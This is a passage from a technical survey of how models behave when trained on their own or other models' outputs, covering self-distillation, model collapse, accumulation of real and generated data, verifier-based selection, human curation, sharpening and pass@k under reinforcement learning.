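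Mobahi and colleagues prove that, with several patterns, this collapse cannot happen within the first (r − 1)/κ rounds, where r is the size of the original labels divided by the permitted error and κ is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest. For the single pattern, r = 5 and κ = 1, so the formula gives four rounds, which is exact. With strengths of 9 and 1, it gives less than one round, so the bound is often too loose to be useful. If the permitted error is zero, each model reproduces its labels, so the labels never change.

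"Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space" illustrates its theory with 11 noisy points from a sine wave. Over repeated rounds of self-distillation, the fitted curve improved at first, then became too flat, and collapsed after the fourth fit. The paper also reports tests of neural networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with more than ten rounds of self-distillation from each of ten random starts. Accuracy on the original training labels fell, while test accuracy first rose and then declined, as the theory predicts. The same pattern appeared with a different loss function, and with a different type of network on CIFAR-100.

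Self-distillation and early stopping both leave a model with a worse fit to the training labels, but they regularise differently. Mobahi and colleagues trained new networks only until they had the same training loss as each self-distilled one, and found that test accuracy differed. These experiments support the theory's qualitative predictions but not its formulas, since kernel regression describes neural networks well only under special conditions, such as very wide layers.

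### Keeping the true labels in the mix

The collapse happens because the true labels influence only the first fit. *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance* (2021) shows that keeping them in later rounds dampens the added regularisation. Suppose each new label is (1 − u) times the true label plus u times the old model's prediction. With u = 0.5 and c = 1, the remaining shares in the example settle at 0.82 for the smooth pattern and 0.33 for the jagged one, however many rounds follow. The general formula is

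remaining share = (1 − u)/(1 + c/v − u).

This has the same form as the stable point in Hardt's account of retraining. The true labels correspond to his stable signal, u is the strength of the feedback, and c/v is the penalty that controls it.

The weight u can also be less than 0 or greater than 1. If u is greater than 1, the new labels subtract part of the true label, which can remove noise. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, allow any value of u and prove that the best choice strictly improves on the original model, except at penalties where a small change in the penalty would not change the error.

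Their argument is short. In ridge regression, predictions depend linearly on the labels, so the new model's predictions are

(1 − u) × original predictions + u × predictions after pure self-distillation.

Its squared error is therefore a parabola in u, and u = 0 gives the original model. Unless the parabola's minimum is at u = 0, some other value of u gives a lower error. Dang and colleagues also show that the best u is positive if the original penalty was slightly too small and negative if it was slightly too large.

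In the two-pattern example with c = 1, the best value is u = 1.65, which gives an error of 0.82 after one round, slightly better than any number of rounds on predictions alone. With c = 9, the penalty is too large, and setting u = −1 reduces the error from 1.26 to 0.85. Each new label is then twice the true label, minus the prediction, which exaggerates whatever the model missed. In ridge regression, this gives the same result as fitting a second model to the first one's errors and adding the two. Gradient boosting builds models this way, and Rodemann and Bailie count it among the algorithms that alter their own samples.

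Dang and colleagues' theorem also covers error on a distribution other than the one that produced the training data. The best u depends on that distribution, so an engineer without labels from it may not know whether u should be positive or negative. For ordinary test error, the researchers give a way to estimate u from the training data without fitting a separate model for each candidate value. They tested this method on two public data sets and on image features from a pretrained network, and the best u lay between 0 and 1 only for a narrow range of penalties.

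More rounds can help further if each has its own well-chosen weight. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) shows that each round adds another setting for adjusting the remaining shares of the patterns. Two rounds are enough to reach the best shares for two patterns, which in the example are 0.8 and 0, with an error of 0.80. With r patterns, r rounds are enough, and in the most favourable cases their error is smaller than that of a single round by a factor proportional to r.

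Those cases are rather special, since the true weights must point exactly along the strongest direction in the data. On real regression tasks, Pareek and colleagues report that test error fell by up to 47%. They conclude that extra rounds always help, which is compatible with the decline that Mobahi and colleagues found, because Pareek and colleagues keep the true labels and tune the weights, so they can always ignore a round that doesn't help. But with limited real data, an engineer can overfit by tuning too many weights.

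### Labels for new inputs

In self-training, unlike self-distillation, the model labels inputs that come without true labels. If the new model has to give every altered version of a photograph the same label, its training works like the majority vote described earlier. Suppose the old model mislabels 20% of the versions. The new model corrects all of these mistakes if they are spread evenly, at two in ten versions of every photograph, but learns them all if they consist of every version of one photograph in five.

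Wei, Shen and colleagues turned this idea into a general theory in 2020. They treat two examples as neighbours if small changes can make them nearly the same. Their main assumption, called expansion, is that any small group of examples from a class has many neighbours in the rest of the class. They also assume that neighbours rarely belong to different classes.

A simplified version of the argument shows how the new model corrects errors under these assumptions. Suppose neighbours always belong to the same class and the new model always gives them the same label. Suppose also that any group of examples making up at most half of a class has at least one neighbour in the rest of that class.

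1. If the new model gets an example wrong, it gets all of that example's neighbours wrong too. The examples it gets wrong in a class therefore have no neighbours among those it gets right.
2. By assumption, a group like this must be empty or contain more than half of the class.
3. Suppose the old model's labels are wrong for less than a quarter of each class. A perfect new model then disagrees with less than a quarter of the labels. A model that is wrong on more than half of a class disagrees with more than a quarter of the labels there.
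4. Training that minimises disagreement with the labels therefore picks the perfect model.

The outside signal is again the knowledge of which alterations preserve the label. The weak point is the assumption about neighbours, which is hard to check without true labels. The assumption fails when the model mislabels a whole cluster of similar examples and no neighbours connect the cluster to examples it labels correctly.

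Accepting only a model's confident labels doesn't remove its confident mistakes. Suppose the labelled data include two photographs of huskies in snow, both correctly labelled, and the model classifies 300 unlabelled photographs of huskies in snow as "wolf" with 99% confidence. A filter that requires 95% confidence accepts all 300. In the next training set, 300 of the 302 such photographs have the wrong label, and a new model that fits the data well will be at least as confident in the mistake.

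A model's confidence can also grow without any evidence. If a model trains on its own predicted probabilities, the standard classification loss doesn't change them, because they already fit the labels as well as possible. But if the model converts a 60% chance of "wolf" into a definite label of "wolf", training will raise the probability whether or not the animal is a wolf. When each update adds one minus the current probability to the log-odds, the probability rises to 69% after one update, 80% after three and just over 90% after nine.

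Mobahi and colleagues also tried definite labels in their image experiments and were surprised that self-distillation still improved performance. However, their networks already fitted the true training labels closely, so only a small fraction of the labels changed. We can infer little from this result about a model that labels unfamiliar photographs.

### Transformed examples and generated ones

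A mirrored photograph keeps the label of the real photograph it was made from, but the reliability of a generated photograph of a husky depends on how accurately the generator has learned what huskies look like.

Suppose an engineer estimates an average from 100 real measurements with a variance of 1. The estimate has an error variance of 0.01. She then fits a bell curve to the measurements, draws 100 artificial ones from it and averages all 200. The artificial measurements centre on her first estimate rather than the true average, so they repeat its error and add more random error. The error variance rises to 0.0125, whereas 100 more real measurements would have reduced it to 0.005. If she knew that the distribution was symmetrical about zero, she could instead add a copy of each measurement with its sign reversed, and the average would be exactly zero, which is correct.

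Dang and colleagues found a related limit for labels when they compared self-distillation on the original inputs with a version in which the old model labels fresh inputs. The fresh inputs offer no advantage when every direction in the data has the same variance. They also contrasted their guaranteed improvement with a result by Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in which a model trained partly on synthetic data ends up worse than one trained only on true labels. The guarantee depends on choosing a good weight for the model's own predictions, and that weight can always be set to zero.

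A generator trained on other data can add outside information. Suppose its average differs from the true one by b, and the engineer draws enough artificial measurements to far outnumber the real ones. Her squared error is then b², compared with 1/n if she used only the n real measurements. With 100 real measurements, the generator helps if b is below 0.1, but with 10,000, b must be below 0.01. So a generator that helps when real data are scarce can hurt when they are plentiful. Using a smaller share of artificial data would limit the harm.

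In 2024, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues tested whether image generators add anything beyond their training data. They used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, to make training images for several classification tasks, and compared these with relevant real images retrieved from Stable Diffusion's own training data. The generated images helped on some tasks, but the real images always did as well or better. Geng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to visual artefacts and wrong details in the generated images. An engineer who can search the generator's training data may therefore do better to train on relevant images from it.

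## Repeated training on generated data

The engineer in the last section trained a model on artificial measurements only once. If each new model trains on the previous model's output, every round adds new sampling error to the error from earlier rounds.

Suppose the real data are n draws from a bell curve, or Gaussian, with mean μ and variance σ². Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, picks the Gaussian under which the data are most probable. Its mean is the sample mean, and its variance is the average squared distance of the points from that mean. The next Gaussian is then fitted in the same way, using only n new points drawn from the fitted curve.

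The fitted variance is too small on average. The points' average squared distance from μ has an expected value of σ². This distance splits into the average squared distance from the sample mean and the squared distance between the sample mean and μ, and the second part has an expected value of σ²/n. The expected fitted variance is therefore σ²(1 − 1/n). Each generation repeats the loss, so after k generations

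expected variance = σ²(1 − 1/n)^k.

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations.

The lost variance turns into uncertainty about the mean. Each generation moves the mean at random, and after k generations these moves have a total variance of σ²(1 − (1 − 1/n)^k), equal to the variance the curve has lost. Eventually the curve shrinks to a single point, whose position is as uncertain as one draw from the original distribution. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves a similar result for very general kinds of data, showing that without an outside source, the loop ends with all the probability on one random point.

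Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the variance estimate correct on average, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance still tends to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is 1. If that factor were 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, one rise and one fall would leave 0.75 of the original variance. With n = 100, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at its starting value. If the estimate divides by n, as maximum likelihood does, a typical run keeps only about 13%.

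The number of generations this collapse takes is roughly proportional to the sample size, n. Suresh and colleagues also study word frequencies. A word disappears for good once a generation's sample does not contain it. If a rare word occurs once in the original text, their formula gives it a 16% chance of surviving ten generations. If it occurs ten times, the chance is 82%, and a word with 1,000 occurrences has an even chance of lasting nearly 3,000 generations. These figures assume that sampling is the only source of error, but a neural network also makes systematic mistakes.

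The best-known experiment with a language model is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text from the previous one. *Position*, a review of this literature by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), examines the results in the paper's 2023 preprint. In those results, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, first rose, then fell somewhat and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later generations also produced some text that the original model would never have written.

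### Replacing old data or adding to it

These examples discard the old data in every generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compare this with keeping the real data and adding each generation's output to it.

They analyse linear regression. The first model learns from T real examples with d features each. Every later batch reuses the same inputs, with labels that consist of the latest model's predictions plus fresh noise of variance σ². The noise distinguishes this from self-distillation, which trains on the predictions themselves. Fitting one batch gives the weights that generated its labels plus a random error e. If new batches replace old ones,

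wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ,

so the errors add up, and after n generations the expected squared error is n times that of the first model.

If the data accumulate, the fit to the whole pool is the average of the fits to the separate batches, because all batches share the same inputs. The previous model is the average of the first n − 1 fits, and the new batch contributes wₙ₋₁ + eₙ. Therefore

wₙ = ((n − 1)wₙ₋₁ + wₙ₋₁ + eₙ)/n = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n.

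When each model trains on all the data accumulated so far, the nth model's expected squared error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times that of the first, and this sum never exceeds π²/6 ≈ 1.64. An intermediate scheme discards old data but makes the nth generated set n times as large as the first. Its error grows in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which increases slowly but without limit.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with growing sets | Accumulate | Same amount of real data |
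|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that when models train only on generated data, the training set must grow faster than linearly with the generation number to keep the error bounded. When estimating an average, for example, doubling the set each generation keeps the expected squared error below twice that of the first model.

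Accumulation keeps the error bounded in this model, but every generation is still worse than the one before. By generation 100, training uses 100 times as much data as in the first generation and the error is 63% higher, whereas the same amount of real data would have cut it by 99%. Because the error stays bounded, someone who cannot separate real data from generated data can train on the mixture without ruining the resulting model.

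The π²/6 limit also depends on the strong assumptions that the true relationship is linear, the inputs are Gaussian with equal variances, each batch has at least two more examples than features, and the fit has no systematic error. If every fit also shifted the weights by the same small amount b, the shifts under accumulation would add up to b(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) after n fits, which has no upper limit. Accumulating data averages out random errors but only slows the growth of errors that are always in the same direction.

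Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested the two schemes on language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Test loss rose over the generations when new stories replaced old ones, and stayed level or fell when stories accumulated. The fall may reflect longer training, since later models made one pass through a larger pool. But longer training doesn't explain the difference between the schemes, because when the researchers enlarged the purely generated sets to match the accumulated ones, performance still declined, though more slowly. The "real" stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests whether a loop preserves the distribution of its starting data, regardless of who wrote that data.

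For a model that generates molecular shapes, the loss stayed roughly constant over eight generations of accumulation. For variational autoencoders (a type of image generator) trained on photographs of faces, the loss still rose under accumulation, but much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. A systematic error in each fit could cause this rise in loss, but the researchers do not identify the cause.

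### How much fresh data is enough

In the accumulation experiments, real data enter only at the start. Hardt analyses language models that also receive new human text in every round. He assumes unlimited data and a model that can match any distribution, so each new model reproduces its training mixture exactly. If a fraction *a* of the mixture is new human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the next model's difference from human text is (1 − *a*) times the latest model's.

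The share of fresh human text may shrink from round to round. The models converge to the human distribution if and only if the shares add up to infinity or one round uses only fresh text. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the remaining difference after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of the original, which tends to zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the difference tends to half the original.

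Keeping all old data slows this convergence. If a tenth of each round's additions are fresh and the service discards old text, the difference halves in about seven rounds. If it keeps everything, the difference shrinks only as t^(−0.1), so each halving requires the total number of rounds to grow about 1,000-fold. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding that keeping old data helps, because the two settings differ in sampling noise. Hardt's model has none, and without fresh text the models it describes would never change. In the linear model, sampling noise is the only source of error. A growing pool averages out the noise but also preserves the mistakes of early models.

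Estimating an average is a simple example of how sampling noise and fresh data combine. Suppose each round uses n points with variance 1, a tenth of them real and the rest drawn around the last estimate. Each round multiplies the old error by 0.9 and adds sampling noise with variance 1/n, so the error variance settles at 1/(n(1 − 0.81)) ≈ 5.3/n. An engineer who could identify the real points and trained only on those would have an error variance of 5/n after two rounds, and it would keep falling. Borkar proves the corresponding result for general distributions, which is that with a constant outside source, however small, the loop has the right distribution on average in the long run, but its samples are noisier than independent real ones.

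Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, give a generalisation bound for such loops when a share α of every training set comes from the original real data and the rest from the latest generator. They bound the difference between a model's expected error on the real distribution and its training error on the mixture. As in the first section, this difference splits into a difference between distributions and a generalisation gap on the mixture.

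To bound the first part, let d be the most by which a generator's output can differ from its training distribution. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the output of one generation is a distance x from the real distribution, mixing in real data reduces this to (1 − α)x, and fitting the next generator adds at most d. After i generations the distance is at most

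d(1 − (1 − α)^i)/α.

With no real data, the bound is i × d, which grows in proportion to i. If a constant share α of the data is real, the bound never exceeds d/α. For d = 0.01, this limit is 0.1 when 10% of the data are real and 1 when only 1% are. Since 1 is the largest possible distance, in the second case the bound no longer restricts the distance in the long run.

The second part requires recursive stability. A generator is recursively stable if replacing one original real example barely changes its output after i generations. This matters because all later data depend on the same real examples, so an unusual one could influence every generation. The permitted change must shrink faster than 1/log n as the training set size n grows. The algorithm that trains on the mixture must also be insensitive to single examples. Stability does not imply accuracy, since a generator that ignored its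 training data would be perfectly stable, and the problem would show up only in d.

Fu and colleagues prove recursive stability for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but only for in-context learning. In this setting, a model infers a pattern from examples in its input without changing its weights. They also find that adding generated data reduces the generalisation gap on the mixture of real and generated data but moves that mixture further from the real distribution. The best amount of generated data is therefore larger when real data are scarce.

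### Sampling a label or picking the likelier one

Much of the systematic error that each round adds depends on how the model turns its probabilities into outputs. *Data Feedback Loops*, by Taori and Hashimoto, illustrates this with photographs of female healthcare workers that don't show whether the person is a nurse or a doctor. Two thirds of the photographs are labelled "nurse". A classifier that always picks the more likely label labels everyone a nurse, and as its labels enter the training data, the share labelled "nurse" rises. This share tends to 100% if people add no labels of their own, and to 5/6, the average of 2/3 and 1, if people and the model label equal numbers of new photographs.

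A model that samples labels in proportion to their probabilities keeps the share of "nurse" labels at two thirds on average. Sampling is less accurate than always answering "nurse", because it is right only 56% of the time (4/9 + 1/9) instead of 67%. Although the average share stays the same, in a closed loop with finite data and replacement, chance eventually removes one of the labels, as it removes rare words. The results of Suresh and colleagues imply that the data would end up with only nurses two times in three and only doctors otherwise.

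Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if a model's outputs differ from its training data by at most δ on some measure of bias, such as the share of nurses. With m new human labels and k model labels per round, they prove that the model's bias never differs from that of the original human data by more than

δ(m + k)/m.

Let b be the long-run bias of the training data. A model trained on these data adds its own bias δ, so its labels have a bias of b + δ. These labels make up a share k/(m + k) of the data, and the human labels add no bias, so b = (b + δ)k/(m + k), which gives b = δk/m. The model's long-run bias is therefore b + δ = δ(m + k)/m. This is the new error per round divided by the share of human labels, m/(m + k), and has the same form as the d/α in Fu and colleagues' bound. With δ = 0.01, the model's bias approaches 2 percentage points if half the new labels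 are human and 10 points if a tenth are.

In their experiments with language models, toxicity and repetition increased over the rounds. Random sampling was much more stable than beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues similarly found that, with TinyStories, the loss rose faster when they generated stories at a lower temperature, a setting that favours more probable words.

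Taori and Hashimoto also made the loop more stable under beam search by letting a language model overfit its training set, although overfitting usually harms accuracy on new data. A model that fits every label exactly, including the rarer ones, tends to reproduce the labels' proportions on similar new inputs. Ordinary regularisation would suppress the rarer labels.

### From new images to copies

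Overfitting had the opposite effect in image generators. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a sequence of diffusion models, the first on real pictures from CIFAR-10 and each later one only on generated pictures. They measured the average distance from each generated picture to the nearest picture in the model's training set. A low value suggests that the model is copying.

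When the starting set had 32,768 pictures, the first models produced new images, but after several generations the models only reproduced their training pictures. The distance between generated and training pictures fell almost exponentially, and faster for smaller starting sets. With 1,024 starting pictures, even the first model mostly copied its training pictures. The training set stayed the same size within each run, so a shrinking training set cannot explain the change. The generated pictures formed many tight clusters but still covered roughly the same overall range, so the variance of the whole collection was little help in detecting the problem.

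Shi and colleagues measured the clustering by entropy, which is lower when pictures are more concentrated. A training set's entropy had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the distance from generated pictures to the nearest training picture. Part of this correlation may come from the method, because they estimated entropy from the distances between neighbouring training pictures, and even a model that sampled perfectly from a tightly clustered distribution would produce pictures close to its training set. The visible copies are more direct evidence of memorisation. In further experiments, choosing training subsets with higher entropy slowed the shift and improved picture quality.

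### Learning from other models' outputs

Generated text on the web comes from many models, so a model that trains on it may gain information from the others' training data. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' generated outputs?*, study several developers who share some public data, each hold private data, and retrain on a pool of text from all their models. In theory and in experiments with language models, they find that the models can learn concepts missing from their own data, but that their performance on shared tasks also becomes more similar.

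Two models that each estimate the same number show both effects. Suppose their initial errors are independent and have a variance of 1. Each model then retrains with half the weight on its own original data and half on the pool, which is large enough that sampling noise is negligible. Both estimates move halfway towards their average. The error variance of each falls to 0.625, but their errors now have a correlation of 0.6. The two models will more often make the same mistake, so comparing their answers is less likely to reveal it.

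The benefit depends on how different the models' errors were at the start. If both models learned the same mistake from the same public data, averaging preserves it. Vu and colleagues document substantial overlap between the published training sources of large language models, most of which include web scrapes and Wikipedia. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile than relying on many.

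### Which disagreements are about definitions

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of it. Three concern error on real data: it rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution: its variance vanishes, whole groups of data vanish or blur together, rare cases vanish, or data unlike anything real appear. The eighth is that extra training data improve the model less than before.

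Some disputes about model collapse disappear once "collapse" is defined. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator repeatedly on accumulating data. Its error score doubled by the fifth round, then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

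When a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to samples from the previous fit, whether it collapses depends on how the variance is estimated and how collapse is defined. With maximum likelihood, the expected squared Wasserstein distance between the fitted curve and the original never exceeds 2σ², where σ² is the original variance. If the variance estimate divides by n − 1 instead of the sample size n, this error grows without limit, because a few runs keep a large variance and their means drift far from the original. The curve shrinks to a point under both methods, but only the second collapses if collapse is defined as unlimited error.

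Claims about small amounts of generated data also depend on the definition of collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also warns that a small proportion can cause collapse. If 0.1% of the points in an average come from a source that is off by one standard deviation, they add a squared error of one millionth of the variance. Like the biased generator in the last section, this source does harm only when data are plentiful. The added error matters little until the number of points approaches a million, and when the average then stops improving, its error is already very small.

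By contrast, *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) claims that evidence suggests small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough to prevent collapse, although sufficient human data can prevent it. Under Hardt's result, any constant share is enough, but the result assumes no sampling noise and no systematic error. When each round adds an error d, the limit of d/α can be too high to be useful if α is small. The theorems do not determine how large d is for current language models, which is an empirical question.

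Other disagreements are about evidence. Gerstgrasser and colleagues report that accumulation greatly slowed the decline of their image models, but Martínez and colleagues had found rapid decline under accumulation with a different architecture and a much smaller data set. Differing definitions do not explain the conflict, and nobody has isolated the cause. Researchers also disagree about which experiments resemble practice. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results rest on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all their real data between generations. This seems right for large language models trained on web text, but these models may still lose rare cases, which Schaeffer and colleagues regard as a real threat.

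Average loss is a poor test of whether a model is getting worse on rare topics. Suppose a language model has an average loss of 2.0, and rare topics make up 1% of the test text with a loss of 5. If the loss on those topics doubles, the average rises only to 2.05. Longer training could easily offset such a small increase, so an experiment needs to measure the loss on rare real examples separately.

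## Selecting generated data with a verifier or a reward

In the loops of the last section, each model trained on whatever the previous one produced. Developers often select the outputs first with a verifier, such as an answer checker, a set of software tests or a model trained to judge answers. The loop then has four steps:

1. The model samples several answers to each question.
2. The verifier accepts, rejects or scores each answer.
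3. Training makes the accepted answers more likely. In rejection sampling, the engineer discards the rejected answers and fits the model to the rest. Reinforcement learning instead raises the probability of high-scoring answers and lowers that of low-scoring ones.
4. The new model answers the questions again.

In STaR (2022), a language model wrote out its reasoning and then trained on the reasoning that had led to correct answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists STaR among the forerunners of current methods.

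Selection reweights the model's distribution. Let pₜ(y) be the probability that the model in round t gives answer y, and let a(y) be the chance that the verifier accepts y. If the next model reproduces the accepted data exactly, then

pₜ₊₁(y) = pₜ(y) × a(y) / (average acceptance rate).

### Random errors and blind spots

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and a noisy verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, making its errors independently each time. Accepted right answers are then 27% of all outputs and accepted wrong ones are 7%, so 27/34 ≈ 79% of the accepted data are right. Each round of selection multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by nine, so 97% are right after the second round and 99.7% after the third.

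Suppose 30% of a model's outputs are right, and a verifier accepts all of them but also always accepts one kind of mistake, which makes up 5% of outputs. It rejects everything else. The accepted data are 30/35 ≈ 86% right, and further rounds never improve them, because the verifier accepts everything the new model produces. If the verifier also rejected a random 10% of right answers, the ratio of right to wrong answers would shrink by a tenth each round, and after 17 rounds about half the answers would be wrong.

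The verifier with the blind spot misjudges only 5% of the original outputs, compared with 10% for the noisy one, yet repeated selection with it reaches a lower maximum accuracy. A verifier's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to what repeated selection can achieve. Most answer checkers and software tests give the same verdict every time they see the same answer. If the noisy verifier did too, the data would stay at 79% correct however many rounds followed.

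Even a perfect verifier changes the mix of questions in the training data. If the model attempts two questions equally often and solves one in 90% of its attempts and the other in 1%, about 99% of the accepted answers will be to the easier question, unless the engineer limits how many answers are kept per question.

### How accurate the verifier has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyse a classifier with two classes that trains only on generated labels. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a right label, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, the new classifier is perfect if p is below

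p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ),

and gets everything wrong if p is above it. The condition p < p* means that more than half of the accepted labels are right. If the errors follow no pattern, a classifier with enough data can average them out.

For the noisy verifier, p* is 0.9, so it could work with a generator that is wrong almost 90% of the time. But φ and ψ do not measure whether the errors follow a pattern. The verifier with the blind spot has φ = 1 and ψ = 0.05/0.70 ≈ 0.07, which gives a higher p* of 0.93, although the earlier loop could not exceed 86% with it. In the paper's simulations with a weak verifier, training on about 10,000 accepted examples worked better than training on more, probably because a larger set lets the classifier learn the verifier's systematic errors.

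Feng and colleagues also trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its standard output was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it generated 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate with the highest probability under the model was that accurate for only 19.2%.

A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the old one, despite having 50 times as much data. Filtering with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. When Feng and colleagues let some wrong answers through at random, the new model matched the old one at a p* of about 0.65, which means accepting 54% of wrong answers. With that filter, only about a third of the accepted answers were right. Their theory puts the break-even point at the generator's error rate, and they call 0.65 close to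 it. But the error rate was about 80%, so the theory was too pessimistic here.

A more capable model is not always a better verifier. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-2 on an eighth of a collection of news articles with human summaries, then used it to summarise all the articles. Training on the generated summaries closest to the human ones worked best. Training on those that Llama-2 rated most probable also improved on the original model. But a fine-tuned Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, was little better than chance at selecting training data. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a weaker correlation between Llama-3's ratings and Llama-2's output. They say self-selection helped here, unlike with eigenvalues, because Llama-2 was choosing among articles as well as summaries, and the additional articles brought in new information.

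### When people choose what to keep

Users of image generators often pick one of several images and post it online, so later models train on people's favourites. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give each image x a reward r(x) and assume that a user who sees K images picks each with probability proportional to e^(r(x)). If K is large and models train only on the chosen images, the distribution after t rounds is

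pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) e^(t r(x)).

This is also the solution to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which maximises a reward learned from people's preferences minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty here has strength 1/t, so each further round of curation weakens it.

A slight preference for one style is enough to make it dominate the generated images. If people prefer one style to another 52.5% of the time, the rewards differ by 0.1. If the two styles start with equal shares, the preferred one makes up 99% of images after 50 rounds.

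Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^(r(x)), where r(x) is the reward for image x, rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The process stops only when every remaining image has the highest available reward. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by generating 50,000 images per round and keeping 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the other classes almost disappeared within ten rounds. The classes also became increasingly unequal in size when the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class at all, because it was more confident about some classes than others.

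Real data limit this drift. Choosing one of K images raises any image's probability at most K-fold per round. Suppose a share s of each training set is curated and the rest is real. If no image is more than M times as common as in the real data, then after the next round none is more than (1 − s) + sKM times as common. When sK is below 1, this factor never exceeds (1 − s)/(1 − sK). With four images to choose from and 10% curated data, the limit is 1.5. With 25% or more curated data, this argument gives no limit. In an experiment with one third curated data, the classes still stayed about equally common while the average reward rose.

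The protection may fail if some users choose images in order to distort the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not defend against such attacks. People's tastes may also shift in response to what the model shows them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) adds this second feedback loop to the theory.

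### Sharpening

A model can sometimes improve by acting as its own verifier. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls this sharpening, which means moving probability towards the responses that the model already rates highly. In the paper's main analysis, the rating is the probability the model gives to the whole response. Calculating this probability for a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response can be very hard.

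Suppose a model starts its response with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, there are ten equally likely continuations. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step, starts with A and ends with a response whose probability is 6%. The most probable response starts with B and has a probability of 36%. Ten random samples will almost certainly include it, and it will be the sample to which the model assigns the highest probability. Training the model on responses selected this way makes it produce them without the extra sampling.

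The number of samples needed depends on coverage, in this case the probability that the model produces its own highest-rated response. Huang and colleagues define a coefficient C by dividing one by this probability for each question and averaging the results. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and checks their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to C. If the best response has 100 words and each word has a probability of 90%, the model produces it about once in 38,000 attempts. Fewer samples are required if a nearly best response is acceptable. Deliberate exploration can also avoid the dependence on C for some classes of models.

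Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question and selected the most probable. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task, and it often beat greedy decoding. Training a small model, Phi3.5-Mini, on responses selected this way raised its accuracy relative to greedy decoding by 19% on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but by only 2% on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school problems. These gains may be too high, because the researchers chose promising combinations for training and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

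Sharpening helps only if the model's ratings correlate with correctness, which they did not for the eigenvalues. Huang and colleagues found that selection could make results worse if the original model was weak. It could also favour short responses, which tend to have higher probabilities but leave out useful working. Selecting the most common final answer instead usually gave larger gains.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

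Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on a check, such as comparing the output with a known final answer or running software tests. It has greatly improved language models' results in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. To reduce noise, researchers draw n samples, with n at least k, count the c right ones, and calculate the chance that k of the n samples chosen at random include a right one:

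1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose a model has a 30% chance per attempt of solving each of 60 problems and a 2% chance for each of another 40. Its pass@1 is 19% and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training changes these chances to 80% and 0.1%, pass@1 rises to 48% but pass@256 falls to 69%.

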